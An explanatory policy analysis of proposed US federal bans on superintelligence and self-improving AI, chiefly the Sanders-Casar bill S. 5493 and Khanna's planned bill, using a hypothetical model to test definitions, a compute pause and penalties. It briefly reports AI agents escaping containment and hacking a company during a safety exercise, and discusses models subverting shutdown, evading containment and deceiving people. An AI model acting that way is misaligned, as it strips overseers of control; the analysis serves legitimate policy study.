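# Proposed US Federal Bans on Superintelligence and Self-Improving AI, and Whether They Could Be Enforced

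## How proposals to ban superintelligence reached Congress

Superintelligence commonly means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw it, set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a federal department to supervise the field. Days later Representative Ro Khanna of California announced plans for a bill against AI that improves itself, and in November Casar called for a short bill against it too. None of these proposals is law.

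### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

People who want to ban superintelligence define it differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). A system could meet the second test even if it were mediocre at most things.

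Everyday usage is looser. Superintelligence usually ranks above artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals human reasoning, but AGI has no settled boundary either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company's new Astra model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same month, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call all AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Because usage varies this much, a ban would cover only what its own text defines as superintelligence.

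Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The argument that this process leads to superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under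 control.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the chain of improvements would be. It could proceed slowly or stall if each improvement takes more effort than the last, or if progress has to wait for chips and slow experiments. It could also start earlier than Good supposed, because a system skilled at AI research and little else might be enough to start it. A ban on superintelligence alone might then take effect too late, which is one reason to consider banning self-improvement itself.

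### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computation called a training run sets the weights, and the developer then has to find out what the model can do.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a very large amount of text and other data, piece by piece, and predicts what comes next. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A rule of thumb puts the arithmetic required, or training compute, at about 6 × N × D operations for N weights and D tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more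 to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, just under the 10^25 at which the Sanders-Casar pause would apply.

A developer can calculate that total before the run begins and forecast fairly well how accurate the model's guesses will be on average. But it can't determine from either number whether the model will be able to find security holes in software or guide a novice through making a pathogen.

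Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems or long computer tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the more successful actions more likely in future. Early versions relied mostly on people's ratings of answers and turned text predictors into chatbots. Newer versions rely on tasks that software can check, and much of the skill of AI agents (models that do a job on a computer in many steps with little supervision) comes from this stage. Reinforcement learning can add abilities that the pretrained model lacked, so testing a model after pretraining and finding no dangerous abilities does not show that the finished model lacks them.

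Testing overlaps with both stages. Developers run capability evaluations on snapshots of the weights during training and then, more thoroughly, on the finished model. Some of these tests measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains at a harmful task by using the model. Most of what anyone knows about a model's abilities comes from testing the finished model, when the weights already exist and the developer has used most of the compute. Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers used a poor prompt or gave it too little time. Some behavior also appears without anyone looking for it. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

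Next, the developer's own staff use the model, often well before any customer can. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the codebase of Anthropic, the company that makes it. Recursive self-improvement would most naturally begin at this stage. One model can help build the next entirely inside the company, so a law that covered only products on sale would not cover this.

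Release is the last stage. A developer that offers the model through an app or a paid API keeps the weights and can still withdraw the model, but one that publishes the weights for download cannot get them back. In both cases, the public keeps finding abilities that the tests missed.

### From an open letter to a Senate bill

Superintelligence appeared in a Senate bill about a year before Sanders proposed to ban it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced on September 29, 2025, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation program for advanced AI. The bill calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence but would not ban it.

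The call for a prohibition came from outside Congress three weeks later. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signers would lift it once there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute also lists among the signers researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as seven former members of Congress. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, put the number of signatures at over 50,000.

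Those two conditions make the statement milder than the bill that followed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute released a national poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to come from the 5% in the poll who favored the present lack of regulation, but wanting some regulation is much weaker than wanting a prohibition.

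On June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the leading AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a company post that AI systems might soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that each version of Claude could then build the next without human involvement. Favaro and Clark argued that this might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. Clark told CNN that the industry had a gas pedal and no brake pedal.

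News coverage made the post sound more drastic than it was. The headline over Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic was calling for a "global freeze", but the article describes a suggestion that companies consider slowing or pausing. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the post, adds that Anthropic did not think AI had reached full self-improvement or would inevitably do so, and that the company would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions. Anthropic had just filed to go public. Even so, politicians who wanted a ban could now cite a frontier company on the danger, as Sanders did.

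On August 10 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause development or expect the Senate to act, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). In the letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published, he based his request on the companies' own promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its models reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were in place, and Sanders told the companies that the time had come.

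No pause followed, and on September 3 Sanders and Casar announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Reporters had no full text until the two lawmakers introduced the bill on September 23. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with no provision for lifting the ban once scientists agree. Only the accompanying pause on advanced AI would be temporary.

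The lawmakers unveiled the proposal the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit. Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban.

CNBC made Khanna's plan public on September 28. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Khanna said the plan drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models, rather than on requests from AI executives.

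On November 5 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), posting "Ban RSI" on X. Casar then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Nobody has yet published the wording a narrower ban would need.

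On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His declaration had no legal force, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). No vote followed. Sanders granted that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

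### Where the proposals stand

A proposal in Congress can get a lot of press coverage before it becomes a bill. A member may announce one with at most a summary. Often the member next circulates a discussion draft, which is a full text shared for comment but not filed. The text becomes an introduced bill only when a member files it, and it then gets a number and is referred to a committee. Most introduced bills go no further.

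The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has been introduced in the Senate as S. 5493. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not advanced by December 2. Khanna's plan appears to still be at the announcement stage. He had shared a summary with CNBC, but Stan's outlet had not seen a bill. Casar's skinny bill is an idea from an interview.

Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so S. 5493 will almost certainly lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the next Congress. The new bill will have a new number and may be worded differently, so analysis of the September text will apply to it only where the sponsors keep that text.

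The new Congress will be friendlier to these proposals. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which lets them decide which bills get a vote and which executives to summon. Gioino expects Sanders to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee and hold hearings there, though the September bill went to a different committee. Passing a ban would be much harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

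### Supporters and opponents

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does research in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The other, Swante Scholz, writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke personally, not for the company. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the bill and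 asked for "a more measured approach". Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in its response to the September 3 announcement, published before the sponsors had released the full text. ITIF (2026) argues that a ban would give up medical and economic gains because of speculative risks and would hand China the lead.

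ITIF's point about China is the hardest of these for the sponsors to answer, because it would hold even if they were right about the danger. If Chinese developers continued their work, an American ban would give up the US lead without removing the risk. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would begin immediately, even without any such agreement. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause on those terms.

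## What the Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban is an outcome rule, which forbids systems with certain properties, however developers make them. It covers superintelligence and any system with a precursor characteristic, a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The pause is a process rule, which restricts a way of making systems, in this case training with very large amounts of computation. The pause would end once a new federal department was running and had issued rules. Developers of large models would then need that department's permission to work.

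To illustrate the provisions, suppose a company trains a model called Heron, which has 100 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens and then does a long run of reinforcement learning. The company hasn't released Heron, but its engineers use it every day to write code and run experiments. In tests, Heron finds security holes in ordinary software but refuses to help when asked about weapons.

### The definition of superintelligence

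Stan describes two tests for superintelligence, and a system that meets either one qualifies. The performance test covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and the disempowerment test covers one that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The result of the performance test depends heavily on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose evaluators give Heron 100 cognitive tasks. It does better than people who do each task for a living on 41, equally well on 23 and worse on 36. It outperforms ordinary adults, few of whom have ever drafted a contract or debugged a program, on 88 tasks, but outperforms the best living specialist in each task on only 9. Heron is therefore superintelligent when compared with ordinary adults but not when compared with professionals. The Future of Life Institute's own definition avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform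 all humans, a standard Heron falls far short of.

The phrase "domains or tasks" could cause another dispute. Heron beats professionals on 41 out of 100 tasks, which is not most. But suppose the tasks fall into ten fields, six with 6 tasks each and four with 16 tasks each. If Heron wins 4 tasks in every small field, which accounts for 24 of its 41 wins, it beats professionals in six fields out of ten. A prosecutor could then correctly say that Heron beats humans in most domains, and the company could correctly reply that it doesn't beat them on most tasks.

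The disempowerment test is about ability, so a system could meet it without having harmed anyone or shown any inclination to. Its threshold is also very high. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, but a system that could cause a disaster of that size and no worse would not meet the test. A system that could help terrorists with only one step of a plot probably wouldn't either. The bill could cover such systems only through its list of precursor traits.

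### Changes since the September 3 summary

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, set a lower bar. Its performance test covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. On that wording, Heron's 23 ties with professionals count along with its 41 wins, for a total of 64 out of 100 tasks. A broad range need not be a majority, so 30 tasks might have been enough if they were varied.

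This wording confused human-level AI with superintelligence. A system that only equals people is usually called AGI, so the sponsors were in effect proposing to ban AGI. Axios reported that OpenAI released Astra, the model its president thought might qualify as AGI, on the same day as the sponsors' announcement. If he was right, the ban as summarized would have covered Astra. The ban would also have gone further than the 2025 open letter, whose signers asked for a prohibition on superintelligence but not on human-level AI.

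According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of Josh Hawley's 2025 Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, that bill also used "match or exceed" to define superintelligence, but alongside the ability to operate autonomously for long periods and the ability to modify itself. The phrase covers far more systems when it stands alone. Hawley's definition also had milder legal consequences, since it determined what a testing program would study and did not make anyone a criminal.

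There is still a case for drawing the line at human level, because software that only equals a good researcher can run as a very large number of copies. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, an explainer from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. A company with a million such copies would have a larger workforce than any rival could hire, even if no single copy outperformed a human. A ban that applied only once an individual system had surpassed people might therefore come too late.

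Under the introduced bill, a system counts as superintelligent only if it exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. That answers most of the objection, because matching people is no longer enough. Part of the objection may remain, since "performance" could include speed and cost as well as quality. Heron's work is as good as the professionals' on 23 tasks. If it finishes those tasks in a minute and a person needs a day, a prosecutor could argue that it exceeds human performance on them too, which would bring the total back to 64.

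The September summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Those words are missing from Stan's description of the introduced definition and from the one in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). If the sponsors dropped them, a company could lawfully keep a system that was one more round of training away from superintelligence, as long as it had none of the precursor traits. If the words remain, the company would have to determine what other people could turn its model into, which is much harder than determining what the model does now.

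The disempowerment test also seems to have changed. Sanders and Casar had included disempowering humanity "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A model might undermine a government just by running a large disinformation campaign. The definition that Cappelletti reports refers only to the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which would be hard to apply to a propaganda tool.

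These changes would not satisfy someone who objects to any permanent ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI companies, responded on the day of the announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that the country certainly needed an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps for a number of years. But he opposed the proposal because its ban was permanent and the United States would impose it alone. The introduced bill would still impose a permanent, unilateral ban, although it would also make an international ban an aim of US policy.

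### The six precursor characteristics

The bill's second prohibition reaches systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Reason quotes the definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and reports that the bill lists six. The magazine identifies two of them, and Roll Call names three others in its account of Casar's presentation of the bill:

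- "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to provide uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The sixth is probably an ability to escape human control. In September, Sanders and Casar named "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous capability, although their summary had no list of precursor traits.

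A system is unlawful if it has any one of the traits. Heron very likely has the first, because its engineers use it to run the experiments that go into the next model. They might argue that it doesn't "greatly" accelerate their work, but Reason points out that "greatly" doesn't apply to "automate". Current models may already have this trait, since Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26% of its research and development in August, according to GovAI. Heron's skill at finding security holes also brings it close to the hacking trait. The weapons trait is less clear. Heron refuses to help with weapons, but it may still have the capacity if it could help after someone had trained the refusals away.

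The six traits lead to two different kinds of superintelligence. Automating research and modifying one's own functions are steps toward a system that outperforms people, as I. J. Good argued long ago. Helping with a nerve agent makes more sense as a precursor to the other kind, a system that could destroy or disempower humanity, because such a system would need skills like hacking, deception and weapons design.

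The scope of the ban on precursors depends heavily on how a court would read "could lead to". If the six traits are only examples, the definition also covers any other characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, which might include better memory, the ability to work for days without help, or skill at mathematics. The phrase sets no minimum probability or time limit. Almost any improvement in a general-purpose model could eventually lead to superintelligence, so on this reading the bill would come close to banning progress in AI.

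If the list is complete, the ban is narrower and developers can at least know which abilities to look for. The phrase "could lead to" might then help developers. For example, a small poker program that bluffs deceives humans, so on a literal reading it has a listed trait. If that were enough, the program would be illegal. If prosecutors also had to show that its kind of deception could lead to superintelligence, they would fail, and the program would be legal. The sponsors presumably don't want to ban poker programs, and a minimum level of general ability or computation would exclude them more reliably than an argument about the phrase.

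### Developing, possessing, funding and deploying

Reason reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, internally or externally, a system with a precursor trait. Stan describes the ban on superintelligence itself as a ban on building or deploying it. The difference matters little, because a superintelligent system would almost certainly also have at least one of the precursor traits.

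The bill covers internal deployment, which a law limited to products on sale would miss. Heron has no customers, but the company would still break the law if its own engineers used Heron in their work.

The ban on possession covers people who had no part in the training. A cloud company that stores Heron's weights arguably possesses the model, and so does an outside laboratory that has received a copy for safety testing. If the company had published the weights, everyone who downloaded them would possess Heron too. Safety testers often want a model with dangerous abilities so they can study those abilities. Their work helps detect violations of the ban, but they would be violating it themselves unless the bill exempts them.

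The prohibition on funding covers investors, though it isn't clear how much they would have to know to violate it. A fund that bought shares in Heron's maker before the model existed invested in the company rather than in any particular system. One that invested after reading test results showing a listed trait would have a much weaker defense.

Development is the act whose start is hardest to pinpoint. Heron had none of the listed traits on the first day of training, when its weights were random numbers, but it may have had several by the end. If so, the company began developing an unlawful system at some point during training, possibly without noticing. Prosecutors could avoid having to identify that point by charging possession, which they can establish from the finished model.

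These prohibitions may not apply to the federal government. In federal statutes, "person" ordinarily includes companies but not the government. Unless the bill provides otherwise, a military laboratory could continue work that would be a crime for a private firm, although a contractor doing the same work would count as a person.

### The pause on large training runs

The pause is simpler because it depends on a compute threshold. Stan takes the figure from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on such systems would have to stop as soon as the bill became law. A developer could tell whether the pause applied without knowing what the model could do, which is the main attraction of such a threshold for lawmakers.

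A model can cross that threshold late in training. Heron's pretraining took about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. If the reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and Heron is an advanced system. If the bill had become law between the two stages, the company could have used only about 10^24 more operations, half of what it had planned. This assumes that the count includes every stage of training, which is the natural meaning of "trained".

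It's less clear how the pause would treat a system that was already above the line. If Heron was finished on the day the bill took effect, its maker could hardly train a bigger version. But the company might want to train Heron a little more to fix a security flaw or make it refuse dangerous requests more often. A strict pause on development would forbid that too, so the rule would need an exception for safety work. A developer could then try to pass off ordinary improvements as safety work.

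Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The pause's threshold leaves room for those, because specialized scientific models are much smaller than general ones. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit. But the ban on traits might still cover such a model, since one that can design useful proteins might also help someone design a biological weapon.

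The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, but the bill sets no date for either. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A department of AI would have far fewer offices to absorb and would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. Writing federal rules commonly takes a year or more, even without lawsuits.

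These conditions would give the executive branch a good deal of control over the pause. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules, which could still meet the requirement that rules be clear.

### Charters, plans and approvals

When the pause ended, a licensing system for advanced AI would replace it. According to Stan, companies could build or sell advanced AI only if the Department of Artificial Intelligence had granted them a charter, much as a national bank needs one from a federal regulator before it can take deposits. Companies that only resell access to someone else's model would apparently need a charter too.

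A chartered company would then need permission for each system. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and to obtain final approval before public deployment. For a successor to Heron, the company would submit its plan, train the model, and then ask for approval to sell it. The company could include little in the plan about abilities that only later testing would reveal.

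Cappelletti writes that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, while Roll Call reports that they would need it before *public* deployment. If Roll Call's wording is exact, Heron's successor could work inside the company for months before the government approved it. The ban on traits would still apply to internal use, but until approval the company would largely be judging for itself whether its model had those traits.

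The department would be part of the Cabinet, and a new board of AI experts would give it scientific and technical advice. Sanders and Casar would have it monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", which might allow officials to examine a model during training. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary treats the ability to self-modify as a warning sign. The same ability is on the list of forbidden traits, so finding it would apparently reveal an offense as well as a reason to look more closely.

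Casar defended mandatory rules by saying that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The comparison supports licensing, since governments license banks, airlines and drugs, and make companies show that a product is safe before the public can have it. It gives less support to the permanent ban, because a drug regulator can approve any drug that proves safe enough, while this department could never approve a superintelligent system, however strong the evidence.

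### Removing capabilities and destroying systems

Sanders and Casar proposed in September that the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing AI systems and the destruction of any that are superintelligent. Dangerous capabilities include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks.

Removing a capability would let a company keep a valuable model, but engineers don't yet have a reliable way to do it. They mostly teach a model to refuse instead, as Heron's makers did for weapons. The underlying knowledge tends to stay in the weights, and someone who has the weights can often recover it with modest further training. If a department accepted refusals, it would be approving a model that still had the capability, but if it required removal, it might be asking for something nobody can do. Some harmful abilities are also hard to separate from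 useful ones. The skill Heron would need to break into a computer is largely the one its engineers use to find and fix their own security holes.

Destroying a system is technically easier, since it means deleting every copy of the weights. Copies of Heron's weights might be on the company's own machines, in backups, at a cloud provider and with outside testers. Officials could visit each in turn, but they would need good records to be sure they had found them all. If the company had published the weights, destruction would no longer be possible.

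Both remedies depend on companies reporting forbidden traits in their own models, and the ban on possession could discourage them from doing so. A company that discovers such a trait already possesses an unlawful system, so reporting it amounts to admitting an offense. Regulators in other fields often deal with this by promising leniency to firms that report promptly. Without such a promise, an executive might decide it is safest to delete the model quietly, and the government would not learn how the trait had appeared.

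### Penalties

An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, though Cappelletti says this applies "in some cases". Sanders and Casar had compared the maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also wanted penalties for attempts and for circumventing the rules, so a company could still be penalized if it moved a forbidden training run to a subsidiary.

Companies would face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty". *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes this as dissolution by a court, so the department presumably could not close a company itself. Dissolution normally ends with a sale of the company's assets to pay its creditors. Heron would be its maker's most valuable asset, but no one could lawfully buy it because possessing it would be illegal.

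These penalties are much harsher than those in Hawley's bill, under which a developer would pay at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying, according to Legisletter. A leading AI company could afford the minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, and might decide that a few months' head start was worth the money, but it couldn't make the same calculation about prison or dissolution.

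*Reason* objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known, serious risk. If Heron's makers saw signs of a listed trait halfway through training and continued, they could be guilty even if they hoped the finished model would not have it. Sponsors who want developers to be cautious have a reason to include recklessness, because hardly anyone sets out to build a system that disempowers humanity. They worry about developers who would accept that risk to be first.

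### How the ban and the pause fit together

The ban depends on what a system can do, and the pause depends on how much computation went into it, so there are four kinds of system. The table assumes that the ban is permanent and applies however much computation a system used.

| System | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^25 operations, no listed trait | Lawful | Lawful |
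| Under 10^25 operations, with a listed trait | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| 10^25 operations or more, no listed trait | Development stops | Lawful with a charter, a plan and approval |
| 10^25 operations or more, with a listed trait | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Heron is a large system with a listed trait, and no charter would make it lawful. The company could avoid the pause by ending reinforcement learning early and keeping total training compute under 10^25 operations, but the smaller Heron would still be unlawful if it could automate research. To keep the model, the company would have to remove the trait and then convince the department that it was gone.

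The department could therefore license only large systems with none of the listed traits, and there may be few of those. General ability and the traits tend to come together, because a model that programs very well is also useful for AI research and hacking. If nearly every frontier model has at least one trait, the temporary pause would in practice become permanent for the most capable models. Some of the bill's supporters might welcome that, but it would be an odd result for a bill that creates a Cabinet department to approve such models. It also suggests that officials would come under pressure to interpret the traits narrowly.

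If the ban on traits took effect as soon as the bill became law, as the pause would, possessing a model like Heron would be a crime before the department meant to supervise the trait's removal existed, and before any official had said how to test for it. Heron's maker could delete the model at once, or keep it and risk prosecution before the department opened. Congress could avoid this by starting the ban on possession later and requiring existing models to be registered in the meantime. The pause would still keep developers from training larger models.

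## What would count as recursive self-improvement

S. 5493 would outlaw a model like Heron partly because the model helps its makers build the next one. Khanna and Casar want to ban recursive self-improvement by name. Such a ban has to specify how much of the development work an AI must do before the ban applies, and neither appears to have published a definition.

### Khanna's bill, Casar's idea and a monitoring bill

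Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Both bans are temporary, so a developer could eventually get permission, whereas nobody could ever get permission for superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill.

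The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license both training and deployment, write safety rules, set standards for kill switches and sealed-off test environments, and regulate the advanced chips these companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. AI companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

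Most of the criminal penalties concern particular acts. Employees would commit a crime by disabling a safeguard, kill switch, logging system or containment system, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Proving that someone switched off a log is much easier than proving that a model had a forbidden capacity. But proving that someone acted knowingly is harder than proving recklessness, which would be enough under S. 5493. Stan mentions no criminal penalty for self-improvement as such, so the agency might have to enforce that part of the ban mainly through licensing.

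Khanna appears not to have introduced the bill or published its text. On September 29, the Common Dreams headline *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) still described the introduction as upcoming.

The ban on changing shutdown controls looks easier to apply than the ban on self-improvement, because a shutdown control is a specific piece of software and a log can show what edited it. The rule on containment is harder to apply, because an agent that escapes a test environment through an unnoticed flaw has evaded its containment without changing it. The final text would need to cover evasion too. The rule on "core objectives" is harder still, because a model's objectives are implicit in its weights, not written in a file that an inspector could compare from one week to the next, and almost any further training might shift them a little.

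Casar's proposal is narrower and even less developed. In the *Machine Gods* interview that Reason cites, he said that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there is better control of the situation. That would leave room for slower or supervised self-improvement. His post on X just said "Ban RSI", and a skinny bill could take either approach.

Two other House members have already introduced a bill that would monitor self-improvement rather than ban it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, the Center for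 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Its evaluators could also ask labs that have testing agreements with the government how much of the work AI completes without human review, and how the labs arrived at that estimate. Harrigan's support shows that a Republican will back a bill on self-improvement, as Casar hopes, but a ban is much harder to vote for than monitoring.

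### What "automate" means in S. 5493

Neither Khanna nor Casar has published a text, so the closest thing to a legal definition is the first precursor trait in S. 5493, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The criticism in Reason that the bill would outlaw today's models draws on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that those models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

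Whether this criticism succeeds depends on what "automate" means. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, uses "automated" for any use of AI to speed up AI research and "fully automated" for research that AI systems run entirely. If the bill uses the word in the broad sense, every frontier lab has already automated its research. But then "or greatly accelerate" would be redundant, because anything that accelerated research would count as automating it. Judges usually avoid readings that make part of a sentence redundant, so they might decide that a model automates research only if it can take over the whole process.

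On that narrower reading, Heron doesn't automate research, since its engineers still decide what to build. The case against Heron would then depend on whether it "greatly" accelerates their work. Prosecutors could cite the press release, which suggests that the sponsors meant the broad sense. But a press release isn't part of a statute, and defendants facing prison could argue that a court should resolve the ambiguity in their favor.

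### Four possible definitions

A skinny bill could define recursive self-improvement in at least four ways:

- Self-modification, in which a model alters its own weights
- Assisted research, in which AI does research on AI under human direction
- AI-led research, in which AI makes most of the decisions and people supervise
- A closed loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people

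Self-modification fits the literal words best. It also resembles another trait in S. 5493, the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. But it leaves out the process that I. J. Good described, in which a machine designs a better machine. Heron could design, train and test a much stronger model, Heron 2, without changing any of its own weights. The definition would also cover some trivial software, such as an email filter that updates its own weights each time its user marks a message as spam.

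Assisted research is probably the easiest to prove, because companies keep records of what their AI tools do. A ban with this definition would also cover an engineer who asks Heron to find a bug in the software that prepares training data. It would apply to university laboratories and small startups as well as frontier labs, unless it set a minimum size.

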